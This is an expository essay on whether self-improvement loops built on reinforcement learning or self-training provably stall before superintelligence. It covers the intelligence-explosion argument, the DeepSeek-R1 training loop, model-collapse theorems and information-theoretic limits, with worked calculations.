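# Can it be proved that self-improvement through reinforcement learning stops short of superintelligence?

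## What a self-improving loop is and what a proof that it stalls must show

In a self-improving loop, an AI system could help build a better one, which could then help build one better still. Some researchers expect this process to produce systems far more capable than humans. Others argue that it must stop before that point, and a few offer theorems to support their claim.

The case for a runaway process is the older of the two. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that outdoes even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Good argued that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

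Good's "unquestionably" rests on an assumption that the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) made explicit in *The Singularity*. If people build a machine somewhat more intelligent than themselves, the chain continues only if that machine can build one that improves on it by at least as large a step, and so can every machine after it. The assumption, which Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, is that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis holds for enough generations, and nothing from outside interrupts the process, the explosion follows by mathematical induction. If each gain in design ability is smaller than the last, intelligence may not rise very far. Most of the limits that researchers now claim for AI amount to reasons why the thesis fails for one particular kind of loop.

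Recursive self-improvement here means a process in which an AI system helps produce a more capable successor, which then does the same. People disagree about how much help is enough. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer describes a working group that soon had to ask whether the term applies when people still carry out some steps, or when they only supply hardware and approve proposals. The process doesn't require a program that edits its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats it as something that can run through a whole research arrangement of AI agents, people, automatic tests and computers, provided that the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. That condition goes back to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces his usage, in which improvement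 is recursive only if the system gets better at improving as well as at its tasks.

A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all domains of interest. A calculator or a program that plays one game perfectly falls far short of this. Chalmers requires a superintelligence to be as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

### One turn of the loop

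The loop that matters most in the current dispute is reinforcement learning on a language model, which trains the model by trial and reward. A language model writes text one small piece at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next piece. The model is called a policy when it is treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output. The base model is the model after pretraining but before any reinforcement learning. In pretraining, it learns to predict huge amounts of text.

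*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes one turn of the loop in enough detail to follow it from start to finish. The team, at the Chinese company DeepSeek, trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero on mathematics, programming and logic problems.

1. A task is posed. Each update of the model used 32 questions.
2. The model samples answers. It wrote 16 attempts at each question, 512 in all.
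3. A verifier scores them. A verifier is whatever decides that an output is correct or good: a proof checker, a test suite, a learned judge or a person. Here a program compared the final number with the known solution, or ran the submitted code on test cases. It ignored whether the reasoning made sense.
4. The weights change. Weights are the numbers inside the model that fix its probabilities, and the update makes high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

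Because an automatic check supplies the reward, this is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

Step four compares each attempt with the others at the same question. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts are right and earn 1, while the other 12 earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt then gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. A right attempt gets more weight when fewer attempts are right, so if only one of the 16 had been right, its weight would have been +3.87. Guo and colleagues also rewarded correct formatting, which this arithmetic ignores.

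Guo and colleagues ran 10,400 such updates. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students, the model's average accuracy on a single try rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

A small example shows how training changes the policy. There are three answers the model might plausibly give to a question. Before training, it gives the correct answer, A, a probability of 0.2, and the wrong answers, B and C, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3. After training, A has a probability of 0.8, and B and C have 0.1 each.

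Entropy, H(p) = −Σ p log₂ p, measures how widely a probability distribution is spread over its possible outcomes. Training lowers the entropy from 1.49 bits to 0.92 as the model becomes more accurate and less varied. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and it is zero only when they are equal. For a new policy p and an old policy q, it is Σ p log₂(p/q), which here comes to 1.21 bits. Training methods often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that this penalty keeps the policy from drifting too far from the language it learned earlier, while the reward pushes it toward success at the task.

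The support of a policy is the set of outputs to which it gives a probability above zero, which in this example is A, B and C. If the new policy gave any probability to a fourth answer, D, to which the old one gave exactly zero, the KL divergence would be infinite. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Before training, pass@1 is 20%, but pass@10 is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. One of the main points in dispute is whether reinforcement learning does more than raise the probability of correct answers that the model could already produce.

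### Imitation, reward and self-play

Self-training is a simpler loop in which a model, or its successor, is trained on text that the model generated. Without outside input, this training gives no improvement. A perfect copy of the untrained policy above would again give A a probability of 0.2, and an imperfect copy can do worse. If the successor learns from only ten samples, there is an 11% chance that none of them is A, and a successor that matched those ten exactly would never produce A. Model collapse is the accumulation of such losses over generations of models trained on earlier models' output, until diversity and accuracy decay.

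In practice, most self-training filters the model's outputs before training on them. Zelikman and colleagues, in *STaR* (2022), had a model write out its reasoning for many problems, trained it on the attempts that reached the right answer, and repeated the process. Where the model had failed, they showed it the right answer and asked for reasoning that led there. Filtered self-training is close to reinforcement learning, but it only trains the model to imitate successes and does not directly make failures less likely. The filter also changes the kind of loop, because the known answers add what the literature calls grounding, which is corrective information that the model's current output distribution does not determine.

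In self-play, the system supplies its own opponents or problems. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Zhao and colleagues applied the idea to language models in *Absolute Zero* (2025), where a single model both invents programming tasks and tries to solve them. Running the programs still provides a check from outside the model, because what they do does not depend on how the model assesses them.

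### Four things that "stall" can mean

Claims that a loop "stalls" or "hits a wall" can refer to at least four different outcomes, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

The loop may make the system worse, and model collapse is the standard example. The writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, compares a closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker, so that the echoes break down into noise. The comparison suits a model that copies its own text, but it suits a loop with a good verifier much less well, because a verifier can reject bad outputs before the model learns from them.

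The loop may also stand still. In step four, when all 16 attempts at a question are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *Composition-RL* (2026) points out that the same happens when all 16 are right. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) counts the all-wrong case among the fundamental limitations of the method. Self-training has a similar problem. Zelikman and colleagues found that GPT-2, a small model from 2019, could not get started even on arithmetic, because it produced too few correct solutions to learn from. Whether the loop stands still depends on the problems as much as on the model, so easier questions or more attempts can start it again.

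A third possibility is that the system keeps improving but approaches a limit, which is the loop's ceiling. Chalmers offers a series in which a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Compounded over infinitely many generations, these gains total about 21%. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, frames the question in terms of returns on reinvestment and borrows the quantity k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a reactor leads to. Chalmers's series has a k of one half. A reaction dies away when k is below one, unless something outside feeds it, but grows without help when k is even slightly above one. The first reactor, with a k of 1.0006, doubled its output every two minutes. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI research in a similar way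 and places the start of self-amplifying improvement at a stability boundary, not at any particular level of intelligence.

Finally, improvement may keep slowing down and still have no limit. If the gains in Chalmers's series were instead 10% divided by the number of the generation (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, 2% and so on), there would be no ceiling, but it would take about 620 generations to double the starting level and about six billion to multiply it by ten. That is slow enough to count as a stall for planning purposes, but it is still a counterexample for anyone trying to prove that a limit exists.

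These last two cases are hard to tell apart from measurements. After five generations, the series with a ceiling is 21% above its start and the series without one is 25% above, a difference that ordinary test noise could hide. The choice of scale adds to the difficulty. Exam accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a curve of exam scores must flatten near the top even if the system keeps improving. Chalmers points out that if an intelligence explosion occurs on one scale, there will almost certainly be another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it does not. Anyone who claims there is a limit therefore has to specify which quantity is limited and explain why it matters.

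### From a theorem to superintelligence

Suppose that someone has a valid proof that a certain loop stalls, in whichever of these senses. It does not follow that AI cannot become superintelligent. To get there, the argument needs three further premises:

1. Real systems satisfy the theorem's conditions.
2. The limit lies below superintelligence.
3. No other loop gets past it.

Each argument discussed below must pass these three tests to prove a ceiling. An argument that fails one of them may still contain a correct theorem and be useful for training models, but it doesn't rule out superintelligence. Its failure doesn't show that superintelligence will arrive, either. The proportionality thesis could be false for reasons nobody has proved, and Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was a decision, by people or by machines, not to continue.

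Whether the first premise holds can depend on engineering details. A theorem about models that learn only from their own text, such as the collapse theorem of 2026, does not directly describe a model that learns from a compiler. Smaller differences between the theorem and the real system matter too. A proof might show that reinforcement learning can achieve only so much while the policy stays within a set KL divergence of its base model. Guo and colleagues penalized distance from a reference model, but every 400 updates they replaced the reference with the latest version of the model they were training, about 25 times over the run. The proof would cover each stretch of 400 updates but would need a further argument to cover the whole run.

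Chess shows why the second premise needs its own support. Performance at chess has a ceiling because the game has finitely many positions and the rules on draws bring every game to an end. In principle, one could work backward from all the finished games and mark each position as a win, a draw or a loss with best play on both sides. No player can force a better result than the marked one, regardless of training or computing power. The claim that chess programs must stop improving is therefore a theorem, give or take some wording. It was already true in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match. Programs have moved much further ahead of human players since then, so the limit lies far above the best that people can do.

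Chess is a closed game, and nobody can draw up such a table for science or politics. Chalmers argues that human thinking is probably nowhere near the upper limit in those fields either, since it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach it recently. This is a plausibility judgment, unsupported by measurement. Still, anyone who places the limit near the human level has to give a reason, and shrinking gains are not enough. In Chalmers's series each gain is half the one before, and the total is 21%. If each gain were 90% of the one before, the system would end at about 2.7 times its starting level. At 99%, it would end at more than 17,000 times that level. All three series converge, so proving convergence without establishing the rate doesn't show which of these levels the system would reach.

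The third premise is the easiest to overlook, because a theorem describes one loop and an AI company runs many. A model that has stopped learning from a fixed set of problems can still help write harder problems or work on the code for a better training method. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) distinguish bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed outside standard, from open-ended improvement, in which the system also changes the standard or the improvement process. They take the limit results seriously, but note that none of those results limits how far bounded self-refinement can go when people keep choosing the direction, which they think is roughly how leading AI companies work now. Salvaggio, a skeptic, asks what the "self" in self-improvement is, and whether the third premise holds depends on the answer.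 Some of the theorems apply almost as written if the self is one model and its own text, but a proof about the model alone covers only part of the loop if the self is a company with its engineers, test suites and thousands of copies of the model.

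## Training a model on its own output

A limit seems easiest to prove for self-training, because the model's own text is its only source of data. The computer scientist Hector Zenil, of King's College London, posted the best-known attempt in January 2026. He concluded that the idea of an AI system improving itself indefinitely on its own outputs was "mathematically unsound" under current training methods. He later rewrote the paper with two co-authors. In the new version, *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) call two of the earlier formulations too strong and describe their thesis as narrower than a universal impossibility theorem.

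### The original theorems

In the first version, Zenil described the loop with one equation. P is the distribution of real data, which stays fixed, and Q_t is the model's distribution after t generations. The next model learns from a mixture of the two:

P′_t = αP + (1 − α)Q_t

α is the share of training data that comes from outside the model. At α = 1 every training example is real, and at α = 0 the model learns only from its own output. A share that changes from one generation to the next is written α_t. Zenil's theorems cover the case where α_t shrinks to zero.

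One of them is about entropy, a measure of variety. Each model learns from a finite sample, which tends to miss rare outcomes, so variety shrinks from one generation to the next. Formally, entropy is a supermartingale, meaning that its expected next value is never higher than its present one.

The other theorem is about drift. Suppose a model generates the heights of imaginary adults, and μ_t is the average height at generation t. Each round of sampling and training adds a random error ξ_t, so μ_{t+1} ≈ μ_t + ξ_t. With no outside data, each generation is trained only on the previous one's output, so nothing corrects the accumulated error and the average follows a random walk.

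Zenil extended the argument to ensembles, groups of models that learn from one another's output. If all their output goes into one pool, the pool has a single distribution, and finite sampling degrades it as it would a single model's distribution. The extension matters less for models trained on different data. If one model was trained on medical texts and another on legal ones, each model's output is outside data for the other, at least until they have passed on what they learned from those texts. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) studied such exchanges and found that models can learn concepts missing from their own data, but that their performance can also become more alike.

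Models may also share mistakes, which would make an ensemble less varied than it looks. In the later version, Zenil and colleagues had 26 language models predict digits in sequences generated by simple rules. They isolated the part of each model's predictions that no mixture of those rules could explain. This part correlated at 0.47 between models of the same family and 0.29 between models of different families. They chose this test after seeing the result of another, so they call the finding exploratory.

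To connect this to superintelligence, the first version added the premise that a system that improves itself autonomously is one whose α_t goes to zero. On that reading, a system comes closer to collapse as it becomes more independent. Zenil allowed one exception, for a system that searches for short programs that explain its data. From 2, 4, 6, 8, such a system might infer a program that lists even numbers and so recover 10 and 12, which the sample lacked. He thought this escaped the data-processing inequality, a limit on what processing can add to information, but the later version withdraws that claim.

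### What perfect imitation gives

The later version starts from a simpler fact. When a successor R learns to imitate text from a model Q, its penalty for each example x is −log R(x), which is large if R gave that example a low probability. Averaged over everything Q might write, the penalty comes to

H(Q) + D_KL(Q‖R).

The first term is the entropy of Q, which does not depend on R. The second is the KL divergence between the two models, which is zero only when they are equal. The best possible successor is therefore an exact copy, R* = Q.

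An exact copy of the untrained three-answer policy from the previous section has an average penalty of 1.49 bits. Pure imitation discourages the improvement made by the trained version, which raises the probability of the correct answer, A, from 0.2 to 0.8. That version is far better at the task, but as a successor its penalty would be 2.72 bits, because it gives low probabilities to the wrong answers that make up most of the training data.

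Throwing away the wrong answers before training changes the result, because the remaining examples are all A and the best successor therefore gives A a probability of 1. The training objective is the same, so the improvement comes entirely from the filter. Zenil and colleagues conclude that anything that moves a successor in a useful direction is part of the loop, and the analysis has to include it. They consider this more important for self-improvement than a universal collapse theorem would be. It is also a weaker claim than the original one, since a loop that isn't improving may need only one good source of correction to start.

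### How quickly outside data can run out

The original argument treated a lasting share of outside data as necessary. Leaving sampling errors aside for a moment, the mixture equation itself shows that it isn't. Each new model is

Q_{t+1} = α_t P + (1 − α_t) Q_t.

Subtracting P from both sides gives Q_{t+1} − P = (1 − α_t)(Q_t − P). Each generation therefore multiplies the remaining error by 1 − α_t. After t generations, the fraction of the initial error that survives is the product

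β_t = (1 − α_0)(1 − α_1) … (1 − α_{t−1}).

As long as no α_t equals 1, this product shrinks to zero if and only if the shares add up to infinity, which can happen even if the individual shares become arbitrarily small.

If α_t = 1/(t + 2), the outside shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The fraction of the initial error that remains after t steps is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × …, which cancels to 1/(t + 1), so the error goes to zero even though the outside share does too. If the shares are 1/(t + 2)² instead, they fall faster: 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The remaining fraction is then 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × …, which equals (t + 2)/(2(t + 1)) and approaches one half, so half the initial error never goes away.

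| Share of outside data | Error left after 10 generations | After 100 | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 every time | 35% | 0.003% | 0 |
| 1/(t + 2) | 9% | 1% | 0 |
| 1/(t + 2)² | 55% | 50.5% | 50% |
| 0 every time | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In three of the four rows, α_t goes to zero or is already zero, yet the outcomes range from no error to all of the error. So the condition α_t → 0, which the first version's conclusion relied on, doesn't determine the outcome.

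The rewrite doesn't remove another limitation, which is that even the successful schedules lead only to P. If P is text that people have written, the loop ends with a faithful imitator of that text, and the equation counts any departure from P as error, even an improvement. A model of this kind can show whether a system keeps what its data contained, but it can't represent a system that surpasses its data, so neither collapse nor convergence within it measures the distance to superintelligence.

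### The cost of finite samples

Real models learn from finite samples, and part of the original argument still holds in that case. Suppose a model generates N samples and its successor reproduces their frequencies exactly. Zenil and colleagues measure diversity by V(q) = 1 − Σ qᵢ², the chance that two random draws from the model differ. For the three-answer policy, V is 0.62.

Drawing twice from the successor amounts to picking twice from the N samples. With probability 1/N, both picks are the same sample, so they cannot differ. Otherwise they are separate samples, which differ with probability V, as two draws from the previous model would. Each generation therefore multiplies diversity by 1 − 1/N on average. With N = 1,000, diversity falls by 0.1% per generation, and about 37% of it remains after 1,000 generations. With a billion samples, it would take a billion generations to fall that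 far.

Rare outcomes disappear much faster than this average suggests. An answer with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in the first 1,000 samples, and if it doesn't appear, it never comes back. Larger samples make this less likely, but even rarer answers are still lost in the same way. This matters for self-improvement if the model would produce a valuable new idea only once in a very large number of attempts.

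Population geneticists have studied this process since the 1930s as genetic drift, with gene variants in place of answers. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) includes a simple case in which each generation estimates a coin's bias from 100 tosses of the previous generation's coin. By the geneticists' standard approximation, a coin that starts fair will take about 140 generations on average to reach the point where it always lands on the same side.

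Under exact resampling, the expected loss of variance within the model equals the variance that the random walk adds to its average. In the example of heights, after 1,000 generations of 1,000 samples, the model would on average keep 37% of the original variance. The other 63% would be the variance of its average height across repeated runs of the experiment. The walk also slows down, because its steps shrink as the model's variance falls.

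The later version says that the calculation describes neutral resampling, not the training of neural networks in general, since a network can generalize from its sample and give some probability to things it has not seen. It also rejects as too strong any claim that entropy falls by a fixed amount each generation, since a model with almost no variety left can lose very little more.

*The Deterministic Horizon*, a thesis from May 2026, derives a much faster collapse for Gaussian distributions (bell curves) in a loop that replaces all real data with synthetic samples. It measures the gap from the original distribution by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event. After T generations, the expected distance is at least 1 − exp(−T²d/(128πn)), where d is the effective number of dimensions and n is the smallest sample size.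 With d = 100 and n = 10,000, the expected distance is at least 0.22 after 100 generations and 0.63 after 200.

The formula has the right direction, but its rate is doubtful. For a one-dimensional bell curve and a million samples per generation, it gives a distance of almost 1 after 100,000 generations. By exact calculation, about 90% of the variance remains at that point, and the average has drifted only modestly.

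Zenil and colleagues give a condition under which the average squared error still vanishes when outside data and sampling noise act together. The shares α_t must add up to infinity, as before, and N_tα_t, the expected number of outside examples in generation t, must grow without limit. If N_t stays at 1,000 while the share falls as 1/(t + 2), generation 998 contains on average one outside example and later generations contain fewer, so the condition fails. If N_t instead grows as (t + 2)² with the same share, generation 98 has 10,000 examples, of which 1%, or 100, come from outside, and the number of outside examples keeps rising in later generations.

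The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. Still, it describes the difficulty better than the original premise did. A loop can remain sound even as the proportion of outside data falls toward zero, as long as it keeps increasing the total amount of outside data.

### Replacing data and accumulating it

The experiment that made model collapse famous came before Zenil's paper. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature* in 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues used OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters, which was very small even then. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles, then had it continue passages of 64 tokens, the small pieces of text a language model reads and writes, until they had an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next generation of the model on that dataset and had it generate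 another.

They measured the damage by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Training on the real articles had reduced it from 115 to 34. Generations trained only on model output did about 20 to 28 points worse. The ninth-generation model responded to a prompt about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colors. The degradation was minor when the team kept a random 10% of the original data in every generation.

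Besides sampling, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists two other sources of such damage: the limits of what a model of a given design can represent and the imperfections of the training procedure. Damage from all three accumulates over generations. The review calls collapse inevitable when models train exclusively on synthetic data, which fits both the theory and the *Nature* experiment. That leaves open how often anyone trains this way. Companies don't normally delete their existing data when a new model comes out, and web pages that people wrote in 2015 still exist.

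In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small language models on simple children's stories, then trained new generations on data that included earlier models' output. Errors grew when each generation's output replaced the previous data, but stopped growing when the output was added to the real data and all earlier synthetic data. They found the same difference in models that generate molecules and pictures of faces.

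The average-height model shows why, if we hold the spread of heights fixed. Let the first model estimate the average from N real people, and let e be its expected squared error. Under replacement, each generation adds another error of size e, so the total after t generations is te. Under accumulation, the second generation's new data make up only half the pool, so their random error moves the average half as far and adds e/4. The third generation adds e/9. The total is

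e(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = eπ²/6,

or about 1.64e, however many generations follow. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a bound with the same factor for linear regression.

By generation 100, only 1% of the data in this example is real, and α_t → 0 as the generations continue, yet the accumulated loop does not collapse. Its training pool grows with every generation, so it needs more computing power than the loop it outperforms. The result is also not self-improvement, because the last model is never better on average than the first, which trained only on the real data.

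Other results that look like counterevidence mostly concern a different kind of failure. *Context Collapse* (2026) recounts a proof of "strong model collapse", in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt a model's progress. Estimating an average height shows how this can happen. If one height in a thousand comes from a source that is 10 centimeters too high, the estimate ends up 0.01 centimeters too high, and collecting more data in the same proportions won't correct it. Progress stops in the sense that the error has a minimum. Whether the system becomes useless depends more on the size of that minimum than on its existence, and in this example it is a tenth of a millimeter.

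*Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) studies models that generate data by removing noise step by step, as many image generators do. Each round of training mixes fresh real samples with the current model's output. With 10% fresh data, the distribution became progressively more dispersed as errors built up, the opposite of the narrowing that the resampling theorem predicts.

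The mixture equation can account for this if each generation adds a new error. If that error has size e and outside data remove a fraction α of the total error each time, the total settles at e/α. That is ten times the error added by one generation with 10% outside data, and a hundred times with 1%. So *The Deterministic Horizon* can be right that even 1% real data keeps the error from growing without limit, although the resulting model is still poor.

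*ForTIFAI* (2025) changes the training objective instead of the mixture. Its method, truncated cross-entropy, leaves out tokens that the model already predicts with high confidence, so that training doesn't keep reinforcing them. It reduced collapse in mathematical reasoning, logic and factual recall in tests on LLaMA 3 and Gemma 3, language models from Meta and Google. In these tests, each generation receives one new portion of authentic text, while the model rewrites every older portion again. The portions are equal in size, so the share of authentic text falls as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, the schedule that removes all the error in the equation above.

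Without the new objective, collapse still occurs in that test. The equation assumes that every outside example corrects the same distribution P. But a new article about one subject does not correct a garbled fact about another, so whether outside data count as grounding depends on their subject.

Tests of recursion on synthetic text often include some real text. *SIGMA* (2026) starts every synthetic passage from a real one, so each prompt brings in outside information. It also distinguishes between restarting every generation from the same base model and having each generation inherit the previous one's weights as well as its data. A result about recursion in the data alone may not hold when the weights are also passed on. The word "collapse" hides many of these differences, and *Position* (2025), subtitled *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, disputes how researchers use it.

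### Autonomy without isolation

The argument in Zenil's first version depends on collapse following from autonomy, which is its weakest step. A system can be autonomous because people do less of the work, or because it writes its own code and decides how to use its computers. Neither kind of autonomy requires the system to cut itself off from correction. Zenil and colleagues now make this distinction themselves, using the example of a scientific agent that reads instruments, runs experiments and submits its conjectures to independent checks. Such an agent might need hardly any human help and still learn constantly from things it doesn't control.

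Conversely, people could choose every training document by hand and still pick only texts that repeat what the model already knows. The data would be real and α would be high, but the model would be corrected very little. The number of people involved and the share of human text are both poor measures of grounding.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model from the previous section, shows that the share of outside text can be a badly misleading measure. The model wrote every attempt it learned from, so if α is the share of attempts that came from outside, α was zero throughout. Under the first version's premise, the model should have collapsed, yet it became far better at contest mathematics. Known answers and test cases corrected it, but they were never part of the text it learned from.

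The later version includes an experiment on this point. It used a library of 11,250 simple rules for generating sequences of zeros and ones, 48 of which served as targets. A program saw the first eight bits of a sequence, picked a rule that fitted them, and then went through 14 cycles of adding evidence and picking again. In the closed loop, each new bit came from the rule the program had already picked. In a second loop, the program received a true bit from a random position in the sequence. In a third, it asked for the true value of the bit on which its leading candidate rules disagreed most.

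The closed loop finished with an accuracy of 53.8% on the 64 bits to be predicted, essentially where it had started and little better than chance. It found the right rule for one of the 48 targets. With random true bits, accuracy reached 99.0% and the program found 42 of the rules. With true bits that it chose itself, it found all 48, in about five cycles on average. All three loops agreed perfectly with the evidence they had accepted, so the closed loop had no internal sign of its errors.

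The contrast is clear, but the experiment's design partly produces it. The paper calls the outside source a verifier, but that source supplied pieces of the correct sequence, which is more than a test suite does when it marks a program right or wrong. Simple counting predicts much of the result. Telling 11,250 equally likely rules apart takes at least 13.5 bits on average, and the program started with eight bits. Its own guesses could not provide the other five or six. The third loop is the most relevant to autonomy, because the program that chose its own questions learned faster from the outside source than the one that received random answers.

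Chess has a fixed standard of success, which is why Zenil and colleagues exempt self-play from their argument. Their worry is more serious for a system that improves in every domain, because it would sometimes have to devise new tests as well as pass them. The more of its own tests it writes, the easier it becomes to mistake agreement with itself for progress. If one model supplies the proposals, the evidence and the judgment, the system is closed in the sense that the theorems require. Zenil and colleagues present this as a danger that a design has to avoid. They do not claim to prove that every autonomous system becomes closed.

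Their positive proposal narrows the conclusion further. They still hold that the Singularity is not near without "symbolic model synthesis", but they define this by what a system does. It must construct explicit things such as programs, equations or causal models, and test them against something independent. A neural network that does this counts, and so would a language model that writes a program, runs it, and revises it when it fails. They write that leading developers have already adopted such methods, naming Fable and Astra as examples, and that these systems are "no longer purely statistical LLMs", though still limited. So, by their own account, the argument no longer applies in its strict form to some of the most capable systems in use.

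They also say that a system would refute them if it kept making discoveries that outsiders could verify across changing domains while only matching distributions, with no independent evaluation or equivalent of model synthesis. Success at reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards could not refute them, because its automatic check is already an independent evaluation.

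## Whether a closed system can gain information or new powers of computation

The collapse theorems are one form of the broader claim that a closed system cannot produce more than people put into it. On this view, no better algorithm could get self-improvement past this limit, because a model working on its own output only rearranges what it absorbed in pretraining. Some people who build self-improvement loops think of them this way. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes training on self-generated data as essentially reprocessing information. In one of the paper's tests, a system that used majority votes among its own answers as the answer key was most accurate in the fourth of 15 rounds and later got worse.

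Two fields of mathematics support the claim that self-improvement through reinforcement learning stops short of superintelligence. Information theory limits what processing can reveal, and computability theory limits which problems a program can solve. The theorems are sound, but it is difficult to derive a limit on a system's level of ability from them.

### Processing does not add information

Mutual information, written I(X;Y), is the average number of bits by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. Suppose that Z depends on X only through Y, which information theorists write as a chain X → Y → Z. The data-processing inequality then states that

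I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

If someone picks at random between a fair coin and one with heads on both sides, learning which coin was picked provides one bit of information. Three tosses provide 0.72 bits on average, because a single tail proves the coin is fair, while three heads only make the two-headed coin eight times as likely as the fair one. A model trained only on those tosses could generate a million more, and a second model could be trained on all of them, but on average neither would have more than 0.72 bits of information about the coin. A fourth toss of the real coin would raise the average to 0.83 bits.

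The inequality concerns averages over random variables. The computer scientist Leonid Levin found a counterpart for individual objects, such as one particular book. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x. The information that x and y share is

I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y),

or roughly the number of bits that one saves by describing them together. Two copies of a novel share nearly everything, and two random strings share almost nothing. Levin (1984), in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, proved that for any computable function f,

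I(f(x):y) ≤ I(x:y) + c,

where c depends on f but not on x or y. As he put it, "Torturing an uninformed witness cannot give information about the crime!" Guessing at random hardly helps. A program that tosses coins might write down something true about y by luck, but its chance of gaining k bits this way falls at least as fast as 2⁻ᵏ, up to a constant factor.

The constant c matters because a program can itself contain information. A function with an encyclopedia written into its code can add those facts to any input. For a self-improving system, the initial information therefore has to include everything the system starts with, including its code and weights. The system can't get around the theorem by rewriting its own code, because all the rewriting is part of one long computation that the original program performs.

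### What has to be random

The data-processing inequality doesn't limit what a model can learn about the "true distribution" P when P is fixed, as it is in the mixture equation of the previous section. People often use the inequality to argue that, because the training data come from P, the first model comes from the data, and each later model comes from the one before, no later model can contain more information about P than the data did. But a constant has zero entropy, so the mutual information between P and anything else is zero, and the inequality reduces to 0 ≤ 0.

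To make the argument work, one has to treat the true distribution itself as random, as if someone had drawn it from a range of possible worlds. The coin example did this by having someone pick the coin. Zenil and colleagues do it with an unknown mechanism M. If D is the learner's observations, B its background information and Y its output, then

I(M;Y) ≤ I(M;D,B).

The inequality holds as long as any other randomness the learner uses is independent of M once D and B are fixed. A test suite, sensor or user whose replies depend on M violates that condition unless those replies are counted as part of D. For a language model, B includes whatever the model learned from its pretraining text, so the right-hand side may be very large. The inequality doesn't give the size of that side or show how it compares with what a superintelligence would need to know.

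It is even less useful where logic alone settles the facts. Once B contains the rules of chess, the best move in every position follows from them, so no uncertainty in Shannon's sense remains for processing to remove. A program that starts with the rules and progresses from random moves to perfect play therefore gains zero bits of information about chess. The same is true of any theorem that follows from the axioms a system already has, and of the question of which of two fully specified algorithms runs faster on a fully specified machine. In such cases, gaining no new information is compatible with any level of skill.

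Other facts cannot be derived from the information the system has. However long it thinks, it cannot work out the side effects of a new drug if none of its evidence bears on them. This limits any closed system, so a superintelligence working in medicine would have to run experiments or read about other people's. The limit does not seem specific to AI, though, because a pharmacologist confined to a library would face it too.

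### Information that is present but out of reach

Zenil and colleagues illustrate the gap between having information and being able to use it with a simple search. The data are a row of n digits, all of them 0 except for a single 1 at a random position M. With n = 1,024, the row as a whole identifies M completely, which is worth log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. A learner that reads only the first b digits gains, on average,

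log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) log₂(n − b) bits.

At b = 512 this gives 10 − ½ × 9 = 5.5. Half of the time, the learner finds the mark and gains all 10 bits. The rest of the time, it learns only that the mark is among the other 512 positions, which is worth one bit, so it gains 5.5 bits on average. Reading a single digit yields about 0.01 bits on average. Reading 1,023 digits always yields all 10, because if the mark isn't among them, it must be in the last position. The learner's gain depends on how many digits it reads, even though the row and the information in it stay the same.

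They generalize this with accessible information, the largest value of I(M;Y) that any procedure can achieve from the same D and B within a computation budget b. It never falls as the budget grows, and it never exceeds I(M;D,B). Two learners can therefore have the same ceiling but very different amounts of usable knowledge, and the ceiling is no reason to prefer one learner's method to the other's.

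In one respect, the point is stronger than the example suggests. Every digit in the example takes the same amount of computation to read and no trick speeds up the search, so a system can learn more only by computing more. In most interesting problems, a better method finds the answer with less computation. If an AI system designs such a method for its successor, the successor can do more with the same data and computers, and no theorem of information theory rules this out.

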